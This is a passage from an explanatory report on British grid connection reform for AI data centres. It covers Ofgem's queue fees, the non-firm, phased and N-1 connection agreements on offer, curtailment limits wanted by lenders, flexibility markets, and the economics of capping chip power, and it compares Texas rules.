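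At that last stage, the developer of a site for lease or sale would also need a binding contract with a customer. Ofgem prefers a contract covering at least 20% of the site's computing capacity for at least a year. A project that missed a milestone could lose its place in the queue and its fee.

None of these checks measures flexibility, but they could be harder for a flexible project to pass. The deadlines count back from the connection date, so a developer that wins an earlier date has less time to meet them. Before they sign a binding contract, customers will also want to know how often the network company might restrict the site's power. The developer would need to settle those terms with the network company early enough to find a customer willing to accept them.

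### Where the reforms stood in late 2026

Ofgem closed its consultation on 16 September and planned to make its decisions later in the year. On 20 November, Anthony at GridteamAI still called the fee "proposed".

A developer with a new flexible project may have to wait until 2027 to apply for a transmission connection. The government expected the new requirements for data centres to be in place before NESO reopened the transmission queue, and Ofgem had expected the next application window in the last quarter of 2026. If Ofgem had still not decided by late November, it had only a few weeks left that year to confirm the rules and change the relevant codes, licences and contracts.

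The fee would also apply to most larger data centres already in the queue. Developers who had signed an offer under the reformed process would have three months to put up the money once the fee took effect, and those still considering an offer would have two. Ofgem would exempt projects due to connect within six months.

NESO and the network companies have been issuing revised offers since the reform, and the dates in them can still change. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports that the grid queue has fallen from more than 700 GW to 283 GW. The 283 GW covers generation and storage projects, not demand. Ofgem found in February that 210 of the 340 projects promised a protected connection date would have their date or connection point changed.

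The data centre queue has not shrunk in the same way. *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026) cites an Ofgem analysis of 7 December that counted 75.8 GW across 373 projects, slightly more than in July. The increase may partly reflect better data. Of this, 8.2 GW is due to connect by 2030, while HM Treasury estimates that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data centres by then. The two figures do not cover quite the same thing, but they suggest that Britain could come close to meeting that need if those projects connected on time.

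Even if the fee clears out many speculative projects, the ones behind them will not all connect sooner. Electrical Review's *Ofgem targets speculative data centre projects holding grid capacity* notes that spare capacity is specific to a location, and that projects may still need new substations or stronger transmission lines. If the 60 MW factory in the substation example dropped out, the data centre behind it would have to shed 40 MW after a fault instead of 100 MW, but it would still need the third transformer for a firm connection.

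## What connection agreements could a flexible data centre sign?

A data centre that agrees to cut demand can connect sooner only if less building work is needed before it connects, because the agreement does not improve its place in the queue. The developer could ask for a non-firm, partly non-firm or phased connection. Developers and their advisers have also suggested a new type, the "N-1 connection".

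In June 2026, Ofgem was still working with network companies and developers to set out a "menu" of available agreements. The table applies the general features of each type to the earlier example, in which a 100 MW data centre would connect to a substation with 60 MW of headroom at peak. A firm connection would have to wait for a third transformer.

| Agreement | When the network company may restrict supply | Largest cut | What happens to the third transformer | Route to a firm 100 MW |
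|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully non-firm | Faults, maintenance outages or heavy loading | 100 MW | Deferred or skipped | Depends on the contract |
| 60 MW firm, 40 MW non-firm | The same, for the non-firm part only | 40 MW | Deferred or skipped | Depends on the contract |
| Phased, 60 MW then 100 MW | Only in the rare cases that apply to any firm customer | None beyond those cases | Deferred until the second step | The second step, once the transformer is ready |
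| N-1 connection | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Possibly skipped | Not yet settled |

Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius say that network companies typically pay nothing for cuts under a non-firm agreement. Payment is hardly an issue with a phased connection, because the customer has no right to the extra capacity until the network company has built it. Whichever agreement the developer signs, the site needs its own cables and switchgear, which alone can take years if the nearest substation is far away.

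### Fully or partly non-firm

A fully non-firm agreement would let the network company cut all 100 MW, although losing one transformer at peak would require a cut of only 40 MW. The extra 60 MW protects the network company if its forecasts are wrong, for instance because other customers at the substation use more power than expected or a second piece of equipment fails before engineers have repaired the first.

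With a partly non-firm agreement, the data centre could run its urgent jobs on the firm 60 MW and use the other 40 MW for jobs that can wait. This would suit software like Emerald Conductor, which already sorts jobs by priority. But the network company would have to reserve 60 MW for the site at all times. At a substation with no spare capacity at peak, it could not offer any firm capacity, so the developer would have to choose between a fully non-firm connection and a longer wait.

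A non-firm agreement can be temporary or permanent. Under a temporary agreement, the network company still builds the third transformer, and the data centre's supply becomes firm when the transformer enters service. Under a permanent one, the network company can skip the transformer. The industry has told Ofgem that it wants a clear path to a firm connection, which means a temporary agreement. NESO's *Demand Call for Input*, a summary of its survey of projects in the queue, also lists "temporary or interim" non-firm connections among the arrangements that developers might accept for an earlier date.

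A site with its own power supply can accept harsher terms. Ofgem's *Call for Input Responses* (2026), which summarises 120 replies, reports that a few respondents considered non-firm agreements credible if the site had batteries or generators as backup. The rules on generators may limit this option. Clark and colleagues report that, under the government's Data Centre Covenant, only "exceptionally strategic" data centres will get help to run on their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for the grid.

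### Phased connections

A phased connection is the easiest agreement for a data centre to comply with, because the operator does not have to cut demand on request. The site only has to stay within its permitted capacity, 60 MW in the example, until the next increase. Operators usually install computers in stages, so the limit may not restrict them much. A developer that expected to use only 50 MW in the first two years would lose nothing by starting at 60 MW.

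The trial's technology therefore adds little to an ordinary phased connection. It could help an operator that has installed more computers than its current step allows, by keeping the whole site below 60 MW while the most urgent jobs run at full speed.

The main risk is a delay to a later step. If the developer had ordered chips and signed up customers for the other 40 MW, a one-year delay to the transformer would leave it with equipment it could not run. Respondents told Ofgem that such delays could make a project unviable, and asked for clearer rules on what triggers each increase. They also said it was hard to forecast a detailed schedule far enough ahead. One solution would be to combine the two types of agreement, so that the last 40 MW became available on a fixed date, on non-firm terms if the transformer was late.

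Phasing could also help planners. If they know a 100 MW site will draw only 50 MW for two years, they can model the network more accurately and may find room for another customer in the meantime. Ofgem is considering whether to make data centres disclose how quickly they plan to increase demand and how much of their capacity they expect to use.

### The proposed N-1 connection

Ofgem describes the N-1 connection as a potential new type of non-firm connection that departs from the SQSS, the security standard for the transmission network, but does not define it further. Judging by the name, it would keep its full supply after one failure but not after two. This would matter mainly in demand groups above 1,500 MW, where the standard also covers a fault during maintenance.

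Suppose four circuits, each able to carry 700 MW, supply an area that includes a 500 MW data centre. Demand in the area reaches 1,900 MW in winter and 1,600 MW in the maintenance season.

| Situation | Capacity left | Demand | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four circuits working | 2,800 MW | 1,900 MW | None |
| One circuit fails in winter | 2,100 MW | 1,900 MW | None |
| One circuit fails while another is out for maintenance | 1,400 MW | 1,600 MW | 200 MW |

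Under the standard, the area needs a fifth circuit to cover the last case. With an N-1 connection, the data centre could agree to shed 200 MW in that case, and the network company could avoid or postpone building the circuit. The cut would be 40% of the site's demand, but it would be needed only if a fault coincided with maintenance. Such cuts should be much rarer than those an ordinary non-firm customer might face.

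The name could also mean a connection with no spare circuit of its own, so that a single fault would cut off the whole site. The current rules may already allow this, because a customer can ask for a less secure design if other customers are no worse off. In the four-circuit example, though, if the data centre failed to cut its demand by 200 MW, other customers would lose supply or the remaining circuits would overload. Planners cannot count a commercial promise in place of a circuit, so the four-circuit version would probably need a change to the standard or formal permission to depart from it.

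Ofgem is studying the technical risks with network companies and the investment risks with the industry. In *Demand Connections Reform*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whiter notes that the idea may need further work. A developer could not yet plan a project around it.

### Flexible connections at distribution level

Distribution companies have more experience of restricting customers automatically. Many use active network management (ANM), a control system that monitors lines and transformers and signals certain customers to reduce their power when equipment nears its limit. A data centre could pass that signal to software like Conductor, which would select jobs to slow. The London trial did not test this kind of automatic link.

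National Grid's distribution company, National Grid Electricity Distribution (NGED), gives customers a curtailment report with each new flexible connection offer. NGED's *Curtailment analysis data usage guidance* explains the data, assumptions and method behind these reports. Before signing, a developer can use the report to estimate how much computing it would lose, although the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumptions about future demand.

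Energy UK (2026), the energy industry's trade body, asked network companies to publish how often their active network management (ANM) schemes curtail projects, how severely, and under what contracts. It said developers would then be more likely to accept non-firm agreements, because they could include the expected curtailment in their investment case.

Past offers may have made developers wary. Respondents told Ofgem that distribution companies had previously offered connections with very high levels of curtailment. A data centre with such an offer could connect early but be unable to sell much of its computing power. If it connected to a distribution network in an area where the transmission network was also full, it might have to stay within the limits of both.

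### Why are tailored offers hard to get?

Many developers say they are interested. Ofgem's February call for evidence, *Call for input Demand Connections Reform* (2026), reported that NESO's survey had found clear interest in alternative arrangements, especially phased ones. The 120 replies show a similar preference. They also cover "demand-led flexibility agreements", a looser term for deals in which a customer offers to adjust its demand.

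| Type of agreement | In favour | Against | No view | Data centre developers in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-led flexibility | 61 | 5 | 54 | 19 |
| Phased | 59 | 3 | 58 | 24 |
| Non-firm | 43 | 11 | 66 | 17 |

Of the 40 respondents Ofgem identified as data centre developers, 60% supported phased agreements and just over 40% supported non-firm ones. But supporting an agreement in a consultation doesn't commit a developer to signing one, and many supporters attached conditions. They wanted the agreements to be voluntary, with standard terms and a defined method for deciding when to cut supply.

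Some respondents to earlier consultations pointed out that phased and non-firm connections were already available to customers who asked. But Ofgem found that developers and network companies do not always talk early enough, so applicants may request the wrong type of agreement because they do not understand the choices. Ofgem also noticed that respondents used "firm", "non-firm" and "flexible" inconsistently, which adds to the confusion. It promised clearer definitions.

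Network companies told Ofgem that they receive too many enquiries to tailor an offer to each one, and that doing so might look discriminatory. If a company gave one data centre an unusual early connection, for example, a competitor might ask why it had not received the same offer.

Ofgem believes the rules already allow tailored offers in principle, so network companies have one less excuse for not making them. But they still need enough engineers to design the offers and a fair way to treat competing applicants. Standard agreements would help with both, because a company could offer the same published terms to every site that passed the same test, and its engineers would have fewer contracts to design from scratch.

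Ofgem promised an update in autumn 2026 on which agreements are available to data centres and what trade-offs they involve. It expected the update to describe the options under existing policy and give a timetable for any that needed reform. *Ofgem readies update on demand connections reform*, a trade press report from New Project Media, also said the update was due in the autumn. Ofgem does not appear to have published it by early December. If the transmission queue reopens before Ofgem publishes the update, developers will have to choose an agreement without it.

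### Have any British data centres accepted these terms?

The clearest British example is the Dorman Point data centre on Teesside, which is to start earlier on a non-firm connection. There do not seem to be any published figures for how many months this will save or how often National Grid may cut the supply.

techUK's *UK energy regulators advance grid connections reforms* says that many demand projects connecting to the transmission network had agreements with both firm and non-firm components. Network companies can therefore write such terms, but many of these projects are still in the queue, so they provide no evidence yet of how the terms work in practice.

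Queue reform may also have weakened the case for accepting a non-firm component. Only about 13 GW of 100 GW received priority for connection by 2030, with most of the rest in the 2035 category. techUK suggests this may be partly because the reform prioritised only firm agreements. If so, a developer that had accepted non-firm terms for 40 MW to connect sooner could have received an early date for only its firm 60 MW.

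No British data centre seems to have published a full set of non-firm terms along with its original and revised connection dates. The trial partners' claim that flexibility brings faster connections therefore rests on engineering arguments and individual cases like Dorman Point where the time saved is unknown.

### Why lenders want a limit on cuts

Developers of large data centres borrow much of the construction cost and repay it from the income from selling or renting computing capacity. Lenders want to know that a site will earn enough to cover the repayments even in a bad year. Respondents told Ofgem that lenders need to be highly certain of revenue, and that open-ended curtailment would undermine investment decisions.

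The table shows how much electricity each agreement would guarantee a 100 MW site that ran at full power all year. The figures exclude the rare interruptions that also affect customers with firm connections.

| Agreement | Guaranteed energy per year | Share of a firm connection |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 100 MW | 876,000 MWh | 100% |
| 60 MW firm, 40 MW non-firm, no limit on cuts | 525,600 MWh | 60% |
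| 60 MW firm, 40 MW non-firm, cuts limited to 200 hours | 868,000 MWh | 99.1% |
| Fully non-firm, no limit on cuts | 0 MWh | 0% |
| Fully non-firm, cuts limited to 200 hours | 856,000 MWh | 97.7% |

Without a limit on how many hours a year the network company can cut non-firm capacity, a cautious lender could ignore that capacity, even if the company expected to cut it for only a few hours. A 200-hour limit would guarantee the site almost as much energy as a firm connection. The limit affects guaranteed energy more than the firm share does, because a fully non-firm site with a limit has far more guaranteed energy than a partly firm site without one.

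A lender would consider more than energy, though. A full cut would also stop the urgent jobs unless the site had enough backup power, and customers might leave after one long interruption. A site with a partly firm connection could keep those jobs running.

A forecast of the average hours of cuts per year is a poor substitute for a limit on them. Suppose the substation's other customers draw more than 140 MW for 200 hours a year, and the data centre has to cut its demand only after a transformer fails. It would make no cuts in a normal year, but would face 200 hours of them if a transformer failed and took a year to replace. With one such failure every 50 years, the average would be four hours a year, but the lender would still need to know whether the site could survive a year with 200 hours of cuts.

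The number of hours could also change for reasons outside the data centre's control. If the other customers' peak demand rose from 180 MW to 200 MW, the site would have to shed 60 MW after a failure instead of 40 MW, and for more hours. New data centres, electric cars and heat pumps could all increase demand in this way.

Ofgem is also considering mandatory curtailment, a separate backstop for times when the system is under severe stress. It expects its analysis to give a range for how often cuts might happen, rather than a fixed number or length of events, because the results depend heavily on the modelling assumptions. Curtailment under a non-firm connection is similarly hard to forecast because it depends on future demand, the weather and equipment failures.

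A contract can still include a fixed limit if someone takes responsibility for the cuts beyond it. The network company could pay the data centre for the extra hours, buy cuts from other customers or build the transformer sooner. Each option costs money, and other consumers could pay some of it. Without a limit, the data centre bears the whole risk. Ofgem treats this as a balance between what the system needs, what data centres can do and what investors will fund.

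Lenders would also want to know when the connection becomes firm. A promise of firm supply "once the third transformer is ready" leaves the data centre exposed to every delay. A fixed date would give the network company a stronger reason to finish on time, because if it was late it would have to compensate the customer or supply the site another way. Ofgem reports that respondents wanted non-firm agreements to specify how and when the connection would become firm.

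Some data centres may be unable to accept non-firm terms even with these protections. Slaughter and May's *Curate, Plan and Connect* (2026) advises developers to explain their business models to Ofgem, including why flexibility may be very difficult in some cases.

### What would the contract have to specify?

The trial partners write that connection decisions depend on whether planners can rely on flexible demand "as if it were infrastructure". To rely on it in this way, a network company would need obligations it could measure and enforce. The table lists suggested terms for the 100 MW site with 60 MW of firm capacity. The hours are illustrative.

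| Clause | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Depth | Draw no more than 60 MW at the connection point |
| Notice | None after a fault; at least a day before planned maintenance |
| Ramp | Reach 60 MW before the remaining transformer overheats; return to full power gradually |
| Duration | Up to ten hours per event |
| Events per year | No more than 200 hours of cuts in total |
| Measurement | A meter at the connection point that records every second |
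| Failure to comply | Automatic disconnection of the non-firm load, then a new test before the site can use it again |

The agreement should limit the site's demand to a fixed number of megawatts rather than require a percentage cut. If the limit after a transformer failure were 60 MW and the site was drawing 70 MW, a 40% cut would take it down to 42 MW, 18 MW lower than necessary. If it was drawing 50 MW, it would not need to cut at all. Emerald Conductor already works to a fixed limit.

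Measuring demand at the connection point would make the operator responsible for cooling as well as computing. At a PUE of 1.3, the highest that HM Treasury expects of new data centres, the operator might at first have to cut the power used for computing by 52% to reduce the site's total demand by 40 MW. A contract based on IT load could let the operator meet its target while the transformer stayed overloaded.

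The ramp time depends on how long the remaining transformer can safely run above its rating. The contract should also specify how closely the site must follow its target, a tolerance the trial partners did not publish. A gradual return to full power matters when several data centres share the same equipment, because they could overload it again if they all returned at once.

The duration and the yearly limit could conflict with what the network needs during a long repair. Once the data centre had used up its 200 hours, the network company would have to find another source of help or pay for more cuts. It should arrange this before it signs, because it would have few options during a repair and would be in a weak position to negotiate.

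Financial penalties alone would not be enough, because charging the data centre after it failed to cut its demand would not prevent an overload. The network company could install equipment that automatically disconnects the non-firm load if it is still too high after the agreed time. Software could slow computing jobs first, with disconnection as a backup. The partners call disconnection a "blunt instrument" that disrupts computing, and they are right that slowing jobs is less harmful. The site would need separate circuits for its urgent jobs, or the equipment might cut those off too.

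This backup would also make the trial's short record less of a problem. A software failure would harm the data centre's own jobs before it could harm other customers, so the operator would have to decide how much to trust the software, but planners would not have to trust it to work every time.

### How far does the partners' proposal go?

The trial partners want network companies to offer AI data centres alternative connection agreements that give the grid operator the right to curtail a site "during specific constraint windows". They also propose electricity tariffs that vary with grid conditions and better payments for flexibility, which would affect a data centre's costs and income after it connects.

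Limiting cuts to a site's power to specific windows is a good start. If a contract allowed cuts only on winter weekdays between 4pm and 8pm, for example, the operator could schedule flexible jobs outside those hours, and a lender could calculate the most computing time the site might lose, which would be 340 hours over 85 weekdays.

But the partners also want data centres to respond to faults, which can happen at any time. A transformer failure on a hot summer afternoon might overload the substation outside the agreed window. The network company would then need either a separate right to cut demand after a fault or enough equipment to cope without cutting demand. The partners define non-firm access much more broadly than their proposed windows, allowing cuts of up to 100% during faults, outages or high loading.

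The trial's instructions covered most of the technical terms, and the report lists the number of events per year as one feature that defines a flexible load. But the proposal does not include a yearly limit on cuts, a penalty for failing to deliver them or a date when the connection would become firm. Lenders and network companies would need these terms before they could rely on the agreement.

The partners also expect non-firm connections to lower costs by avoiding unnecessary construction. A permanent non-firm agreement would do this, because the network company would never have to build the third transformer. If the data centre later moves to a firm connection, as the industry wants, the network company would still have to build the transformer. The data centre would connect sooner, but consumers would save money only from the delay in construction.

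## Would cuts be paid for, or compulsory?

Besides connection agreements, Ofgem is exploring two other ways for data centres to cut demand. A data centre could sell cuts as a voluntary flexibility service, or NESO could order them when the whole system is under severe stress. Ofgem would rely on voluntary cuts first and treat mandatory ones as a possible backstop.

One site could be subject to all three arrangements. At the 100 MW data centre with 60 MW of firm capacity and 40 MW of non-firm, the network company could restrict the 40 MW without paying after a local fault. On an ordinary winter evening, the operator could sell NESO a 20 MW cut. In a national emergency, NESO might order a cut whether or not the operator had sold one.

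The operator could not sell a cut that the network company was already imposing. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius define a flexible load accordingly, as a customer "that is paid to deliver measurable reductions" while nobody is curtailing it for another reason.

### The case for paying

A cut costs some data centres much more than others, and each operator knows its own costs better than Ofgem or NESO does. If NESO offers a payment, a company training a model might pause for a few hours while a company running a chatbot carries on. A compulsory cut of the same size would affect both. Developers have also told Ofgem that they may be willing to design flexibility into a new site if it gets them connected earlier.

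The drawback of paying for cuts is that an operator can stop selling them. A site that offers cuts this winter may have a customer next winter who wants every chip running. NESO would need long contracts with penalties before it relied on these cuts to plan for fewer power stations.

Ofgem planned to set up a Flex Technical Taskforce in late June 2026 to study how much flexibility the system needs and how much data centres can offer. The taskforce was due to report to the AI Energy Council in the autumn, and Ofgem would then develop and consult on any wider policy change. Developers applying in the next window may therefore know the direction of policy but not the final rules.

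### The case for a compulsory backstop

NESO has to judge years ahead how much demand the system can meet on the worst winter evening. It does not know how many data centres will connect, how much power they will use or how much generation will be available, so it makes cautious assumptions.

Suppose NESO is confident that it can supply 4 GW of data centres on that evening. It can safely accept no more than that if it can never order them to cut their demand. If it can order a 40% cut, it can accept 6.7 GW, because 60% of 6.7 GW is 4 GW. The extra 2.7 GW could run normally on all but a few evenings. Ofgem's main argument for a backstop is that a reliable way to handle emergencies lets NESO take more risk and connect more data centres quickly.

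Britain already has cruder compulsory cuts. Network companies can disconnect customers in an emergency, and automatic equipment disconnected more than a million in August 2019. A backstop aimed at data centres could protect homes and other businesses by cutting demand at sites that often have their own backup power.

Data centre operators and trade associations told Ofgem that mandatory measures would cause problems for some business models and make sites harder to finance. A rare cut would itself cost little, since stopping a site completely for ten hours a year would reduce its annual electricity use by about 0.1%. Lenders would mainly want a yearly limit on the hours of cuts, as with non-firm connections, but NESO might use up those hours in a bad winter.

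A power to order cuts could also weaken the voluntary market. If NESO can order cuts without paying for them, it has less reason to buy them. The rules could prevent this by requiring NESO to use the services it pays for before it orders anyone to cut.

When the idea emerged, Ofgem was not yet proposing immediate mandatory controls, according to Data Centre Review's *Ofgem considers data centre curtailment during grid stress* (2026). Ofgem expected to consult in autumn 2026 and to confirm then whether it needed a mechanism, how the mechanism would work and what effect it would have. As of early December, Ofgem does not appear to have published the consultation.

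Developers still do not know what would trigger an order to cut demand, how deep or long a cut could be, or whether anyone would compensate them. Ofgem has also left open whether it would put the power to order cuts in connection agreements or in the Grid Code, the technical rules for everyone who uses the transmission system. A change to the Grid Code could more easily apply to data centres that are already running.

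### Where could a data centre sell its flexibility today?

For years, large industrial users have been paid to cut their electricity demand. REA's *Data Centre Flex 101* (2026) gives aluminium smelters and cement kilns as examples, and describes data centres as "now joining that club". The table lists the main British markets and dates each price, because prices change from auction to auction.

| Market | What the data centre would sell | Main entry rules | Price |
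|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity Market | A promise to cut demand if the country runs short of power | At least 1 MW, alone or combined with others; qualification before the auction; penalties for failure | £60 per kW per year for delivery four years ahead, £20 for the year ahead (March 2025 auctions) |
| Balancing Mechanism | A change in demand on NESO's instruction, often within minutes | At least 1 MW; approved metering and a data link to NESO | Set by each offer; above £5,000 per MWh for one power station on 8 January 2025 |
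| Demand Flexibility Service | A cut or increase in a period NESO announces in advance | Half-hourly metering and a registered provider | £3,000 per MWh guaranteed in tests in its first two winters; competitive bids since late 2024 |
| Reserve and frequency services | Readiness to respond within seconds or minutes | At least 1 MW; strict speed and metering rules | Set by frequent auctions, per MW for each hour on standby |
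| Wholesale market | Electricity the site would otherwise have used | Half-hourly metering; access through a supplier or aggregator | Roughly £80 per MWh on average in 2025 |
| Local flexibility markets | A cut in a particular area for a distribution company | A site in an area where the company needs help | Varies by area |

In the Capacity Market, NESO normally gives about four hours' warning of a possible shortage, which would be more than enough for the London cluster. The scheme pays for "derated" capacity, the amount the government expects to be available when needed, so a site offering 1 MW earns less than the full price for 1 MW. Emissions limits effectively rule out new diesel generators.

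Businesses and households already win a good deal of this money. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026), customers who adjust their demand secured agreements for 2.6 GW in the latest four-year-ahead auction and 0.7 GW in the latest one-year-ahead auction. Large data centres would be big sellers in the other NESO markets. A single 500 MW data centre that cut its demand by 40% would offer 200 MW, more than the 170 MW of new flexibility from industry and commerce that NESO set as its first-year target and met.

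A smaller site can sell its flexibility through an aggregator, which combines offers from many customers into one. Since 2024, aggregators have been able to trade in the wholesale market without being the customer's electricity supplier. But the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and Ofgem have found that some business supply contracts may prevent customers from using an aggregator. Two companies can also claim the same site's flexibility, and the industry is still arguing over how much compensation aggregators should pay suppliers.

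NESO sometimes skips a cheaper offer and accepts a more expensive one, for instance because the cheaper provider is in the wrong place. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that the share of offers NESO skips is 8 to 12 percentage points lower than in 2025. *Flex Off* (Bell, 2026) discusses a debate that followed the merger of NESO's Demand Flexibility Service with its Local Constraint Market, which pays customers to use more power where the network cannot carry surplus wind generation away.

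### What is a megawatt-hour of computing worth?

The London cluster drew 130 kW for 96 chips, or 1.35 kW for each chip and its share of the other IT equipment. One megawatt-hour (MWh) therefore runs about 740 chips for an hour.

Cloud companies advertised chips of this generation for roughly $4 to $6 an hour around the start of 2026, or about £3 to £4.50. Customers who sign long contracts usually pay less, and prices can change quickly. At an assumed price of £4, the computing is worth:

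740 chip-hours × £4 = £2,960 per MWh

It would be worth £1,480 at £2 an hour and £4,440 at £6. The operator also saves on electricity, but even at £200 per MWh the saving offsets only about 7% of the loss at the £4 price.

An aluminium smelter uses about 14 MWh to make a tonne of metal. If the metal sells for £2,000, each MWh produces about £140 of aluminium, one-twentieth of the value of the computing a data centre does with the same energy. A payment large enough for a smelter to stop for an hour may therefore be far too small for a data centre.

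### Why slow the chips instead of stopping them?

A power cap loses less work because the last part of a chip's speed takes the most power. To run faster, a chip usually needs a higher voltage as well as a faster clock. Its power use rises with the clock speed and the square of the voltage, so when voltage and speed rise together, the power that goes into computing rises roughly with the cube of the speed.

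A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose a chip uses 20% of its full power when idle, at the lower end of the range that Mughees and colleagues give for idle equipment. If *s* is its speed as a fraction of full speed, its power use *P* as a fraction of full power is:

*P* = 0.2 + 0.8*s*³

To cut power by 40%, *P* has to fall to 0.6, so *s*³ is 0.5 and *s* is about 0.79. The chip loses only about 21% of its speed. The table compares this with other ways to make the same cut to a cluster's power.

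| Method | Work lost | Chip-hours lost per MWh saved | Value lost per MWh at £4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap all the chips | 21% | 380 | About £1,500 |
| Switch off 40% of the chips and their equipment | 40% | 740 | About £3,000 |
| Pause half the chips and leave them idle | 50% | 925 | About £3,700 |

Pausing jobs does worst because idle chips still draw power. A paused job also takes time to restart and may lose unsaved work, although Conductor can limit the loss by pausing jobs just after they save.

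Real chips will not follow the model exactly. Their voltage has a lower limit, so deep caps save less power for each unit of speed lost. But a job that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory may hardly slow down. The model cannot be checked against a measured cost per MWh without throughput figures for the jobs that Conductor slowed in London.

The operator may not lose money straight away. A customer who rents a chip by the hour still pays when the chip runs slowly, but gets less work for the money and will probably want a discount. If the site has spare chips later, it can catch up on the delayed work, and the loss is then closer to the cost of a delay than to the full value of the computing.

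### Do flexibility payments cover the loss?

The average wholesale electricity price of £80 per MWh would pay for only about 5% of the work a data centre loses under a power cap. The £3,000 per MWh that the Demand Flexibility Service once guaranteed would have covered the loss from either a cap or a complete switch-off. The price of more than £5,000 per MWh on 8 January 2025 would have left a profit, but such prices are rare.

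The Capacity Market is more attractive because it pays data centres to be available, even if they never have to cut. At £60 per kW, a data centre would earn £60,000 a year for each derated megawatt. That would cover the losses from about 40 hours with the chips capped or 20 hours with them off. At £20 per kW, the payment would cover about 13 hours capped or seven hours off. Shortages severe enough to trigger the scheme have been very rare, so most sellers would expect to lose far less than they earn.

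However, the payment is much too small to fund a permanent discount for flexible customers. A megawatt of computing provides about 6.5 million chip-hours a year, so £60,000 comes to less than a penny per chip-hour. Taking 10% off a £4 hourly price would cost the operator £2.6 million a year. If customers insist on such a discount before they accept slower service, the operator has to recover the money elsewhere.

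An earlier connection could provide it. In Ofgem's model of a 100 MW data centre, described earlier, connecting in 2029 instead of 2032 adds £47 million to the project's value, or about £16 million for each year gained. Connecting in 2032 instead of 2035 adds about £12 million for each year gained. The table compares these gains with the income and losses from a 40 MW cut, treating all 40 MW as IT load.

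| Item for a 100 MW site | Amount |
|---|---|
| Connecting a year earlier | Gain of £12–16 million |
| Capacity Market income on 40 MW, at £60 per kW before derating | Gain of £2.4 million a year |
| Cutting 40 MW for four hours a year | Loss of £0.2–0.5 million |
| Cutting 40 MW for 200 hours a year | Loss of £12–24 million |

The lower loss in each range assumes power caps, and the higher one assumes the operator switches equipment off.

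Connecting a year earlier is worth at least five times as much as a year of Capacity Market income, so it is the bigger incentive. The gain clearly outweighs the cost of a few hours of cuts after rare faults. But on Ofgem's figures, 200 hours of cuts a year could wipe out the gain, especially if the operator has to switch chips off.

This comparison probably understates the gain from flexibility for some companies. Ofgem's average building cost of £9.5 million per megawatt seems too low to include the chips, so the model probably shows the gain to a company that owns the building. A company that also sells the computing would gain more from an early start. Even with 200 hours of cuts, it could run at 99% of full output for a year in which it would otherwise have had no connection.

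Batteries could reduce the loss further. Energy Systems Catapult's *Data centres as energy flexibility assets* describes technology from Verrus, an American data centre company, that can cut a site's grid demand by up to 100% within a minute by switching to large batteries. A data centre could sell those batteries' services when it does not need them, but it would face plenty of competition. Britain had 7.5 GW of grid-scale batteries in 2025, including a record 2.3 GW added that year.

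### The partners' market and tariff proposals

The trial partners want a market for "Compute-as-Flexibility", with payments high enough to attract many kinds of large customer. They argue that the income would lower the cost of computing for British companies and reduce what consumers pay for networks and power stations.

They do not propose a price, a buyer or a contract length. Existing markets let data centres sell many of the same services, so a separate market would need to offer something extra. The best candidate is a long-term payment for cuts that relieve a specific part of the network. NGET could then compare the payment with the cost of a new transformer, but it would need permission under the planning rules to rely on the cut.

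The price would have to reflect what the grid saves. If a network company can avoid buying a £10 million transformer, it should not pay data centres £20 million to reduce their demand, even if the lost computing is worth that much. Consumers would also need protection from paying for cuts that never happened. Buyers usually measure a cut against a forecast of what the customer would otherwise have used. A data centre can schedule its jobs, so it could run extra work beforehand to raise that forecast, then get paid for returning to normal.

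The partners also propose transmission tariffs that vary with grid conditions and better payments for shifting demand. They argue that a data centre that moves its training to windy hours should pay less for energy. They cite the ten-hour "doldrums" test as proof that a cluster can do this, but the carbon test is better evidence because the cluster had to follow a changing signal instead of holding a steady cut.

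Britain already has a limited version of this idea. Much of a large customer's transmission bill is fixed, but in some areas part of it depends on the customer's demand in the three winter half-hours when national demand peaks, known as "triads". A data centre can save money by guessing when these will fall and using less power then. Unlike the partners' tariff, which might respond to local faults and daily changes in the wind, this charge does not vary with either.

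A variable tariff would mainly influence sites with spare chips. Suppose electricity costs £100 per MWh less at night than at the evening peak. A site that can run the same job overnight on idle chips saves £100 for each MWh it moves and loses little, but a site whose chips are always busy would give up about £1,500 of computing for the same saving. The partners' example is likely to be the second kind, because companies usually run the chips on large training jobs as hard as they can.

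The UK Government is moving towards lower electricity prices in areas where extra demand would help the grid, but not in the way the partners want. It has promised cheaper electricity for data centres in AI Growth Zones in those areas, which encourages developers to build there but doesn't encourage them to use power at the right time. Ministers also plan to take powers to remove certain levies from electricity that customers use when they raise their demand to help the grid. This could make it cheaper for a Scottish data centre to use more power when there is surplus wind.

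### Texas: compulsory cuts for large new sites

Texas law provides for both paid and compulsory cuts. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers new customers with demand of 75 MW or more. Sites that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility curtail them when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to cut customers off to prevent a wider collapse.

The law also requires developers to disclose backup generators that can supply at least half of a site's demand. In an emergency, after using the market services available to it, ERCOT can direct these sites to run their generators or reduce demand. A site with good backup can therefore keep computing while it relieves the grid.

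The law also requires the state's utility commission to create a paid service for large customers that agree to cut demand before an expected emergency. These customers must be given at least 24 hours' notice, and they must keep their demand down until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely let them return. Customers that already cut back in response to high prices cannot join, which should prevent Texas from paying twice for the same reduction.

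Twenty-four hours' notice is far more than the London cluster needed, and a data centre could use it to save its computing jobs and move customers' work elsewhere. But a network operator couldn't give that much notice of a transformer failure. The Texas rules mainly address statewide power shortages, while many British sites are waiting for local network capacity.

The law does not seem to have put developers off applying. Requests to connect large loads in Texas rose from about 63 GW at the end of 2024 to more than 200 GW a year later. This is weak evidence about investment, because some applications in Texas are speculative too, and lenders may still turn projects down. The compulsory rules have applied to newly connected sites only since the start of 2026, so it is too early to judge how often ERCOT will use them.

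Across the United States, data centre companies and utilities want to make deals but are still looking for common operating guidelines, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026).

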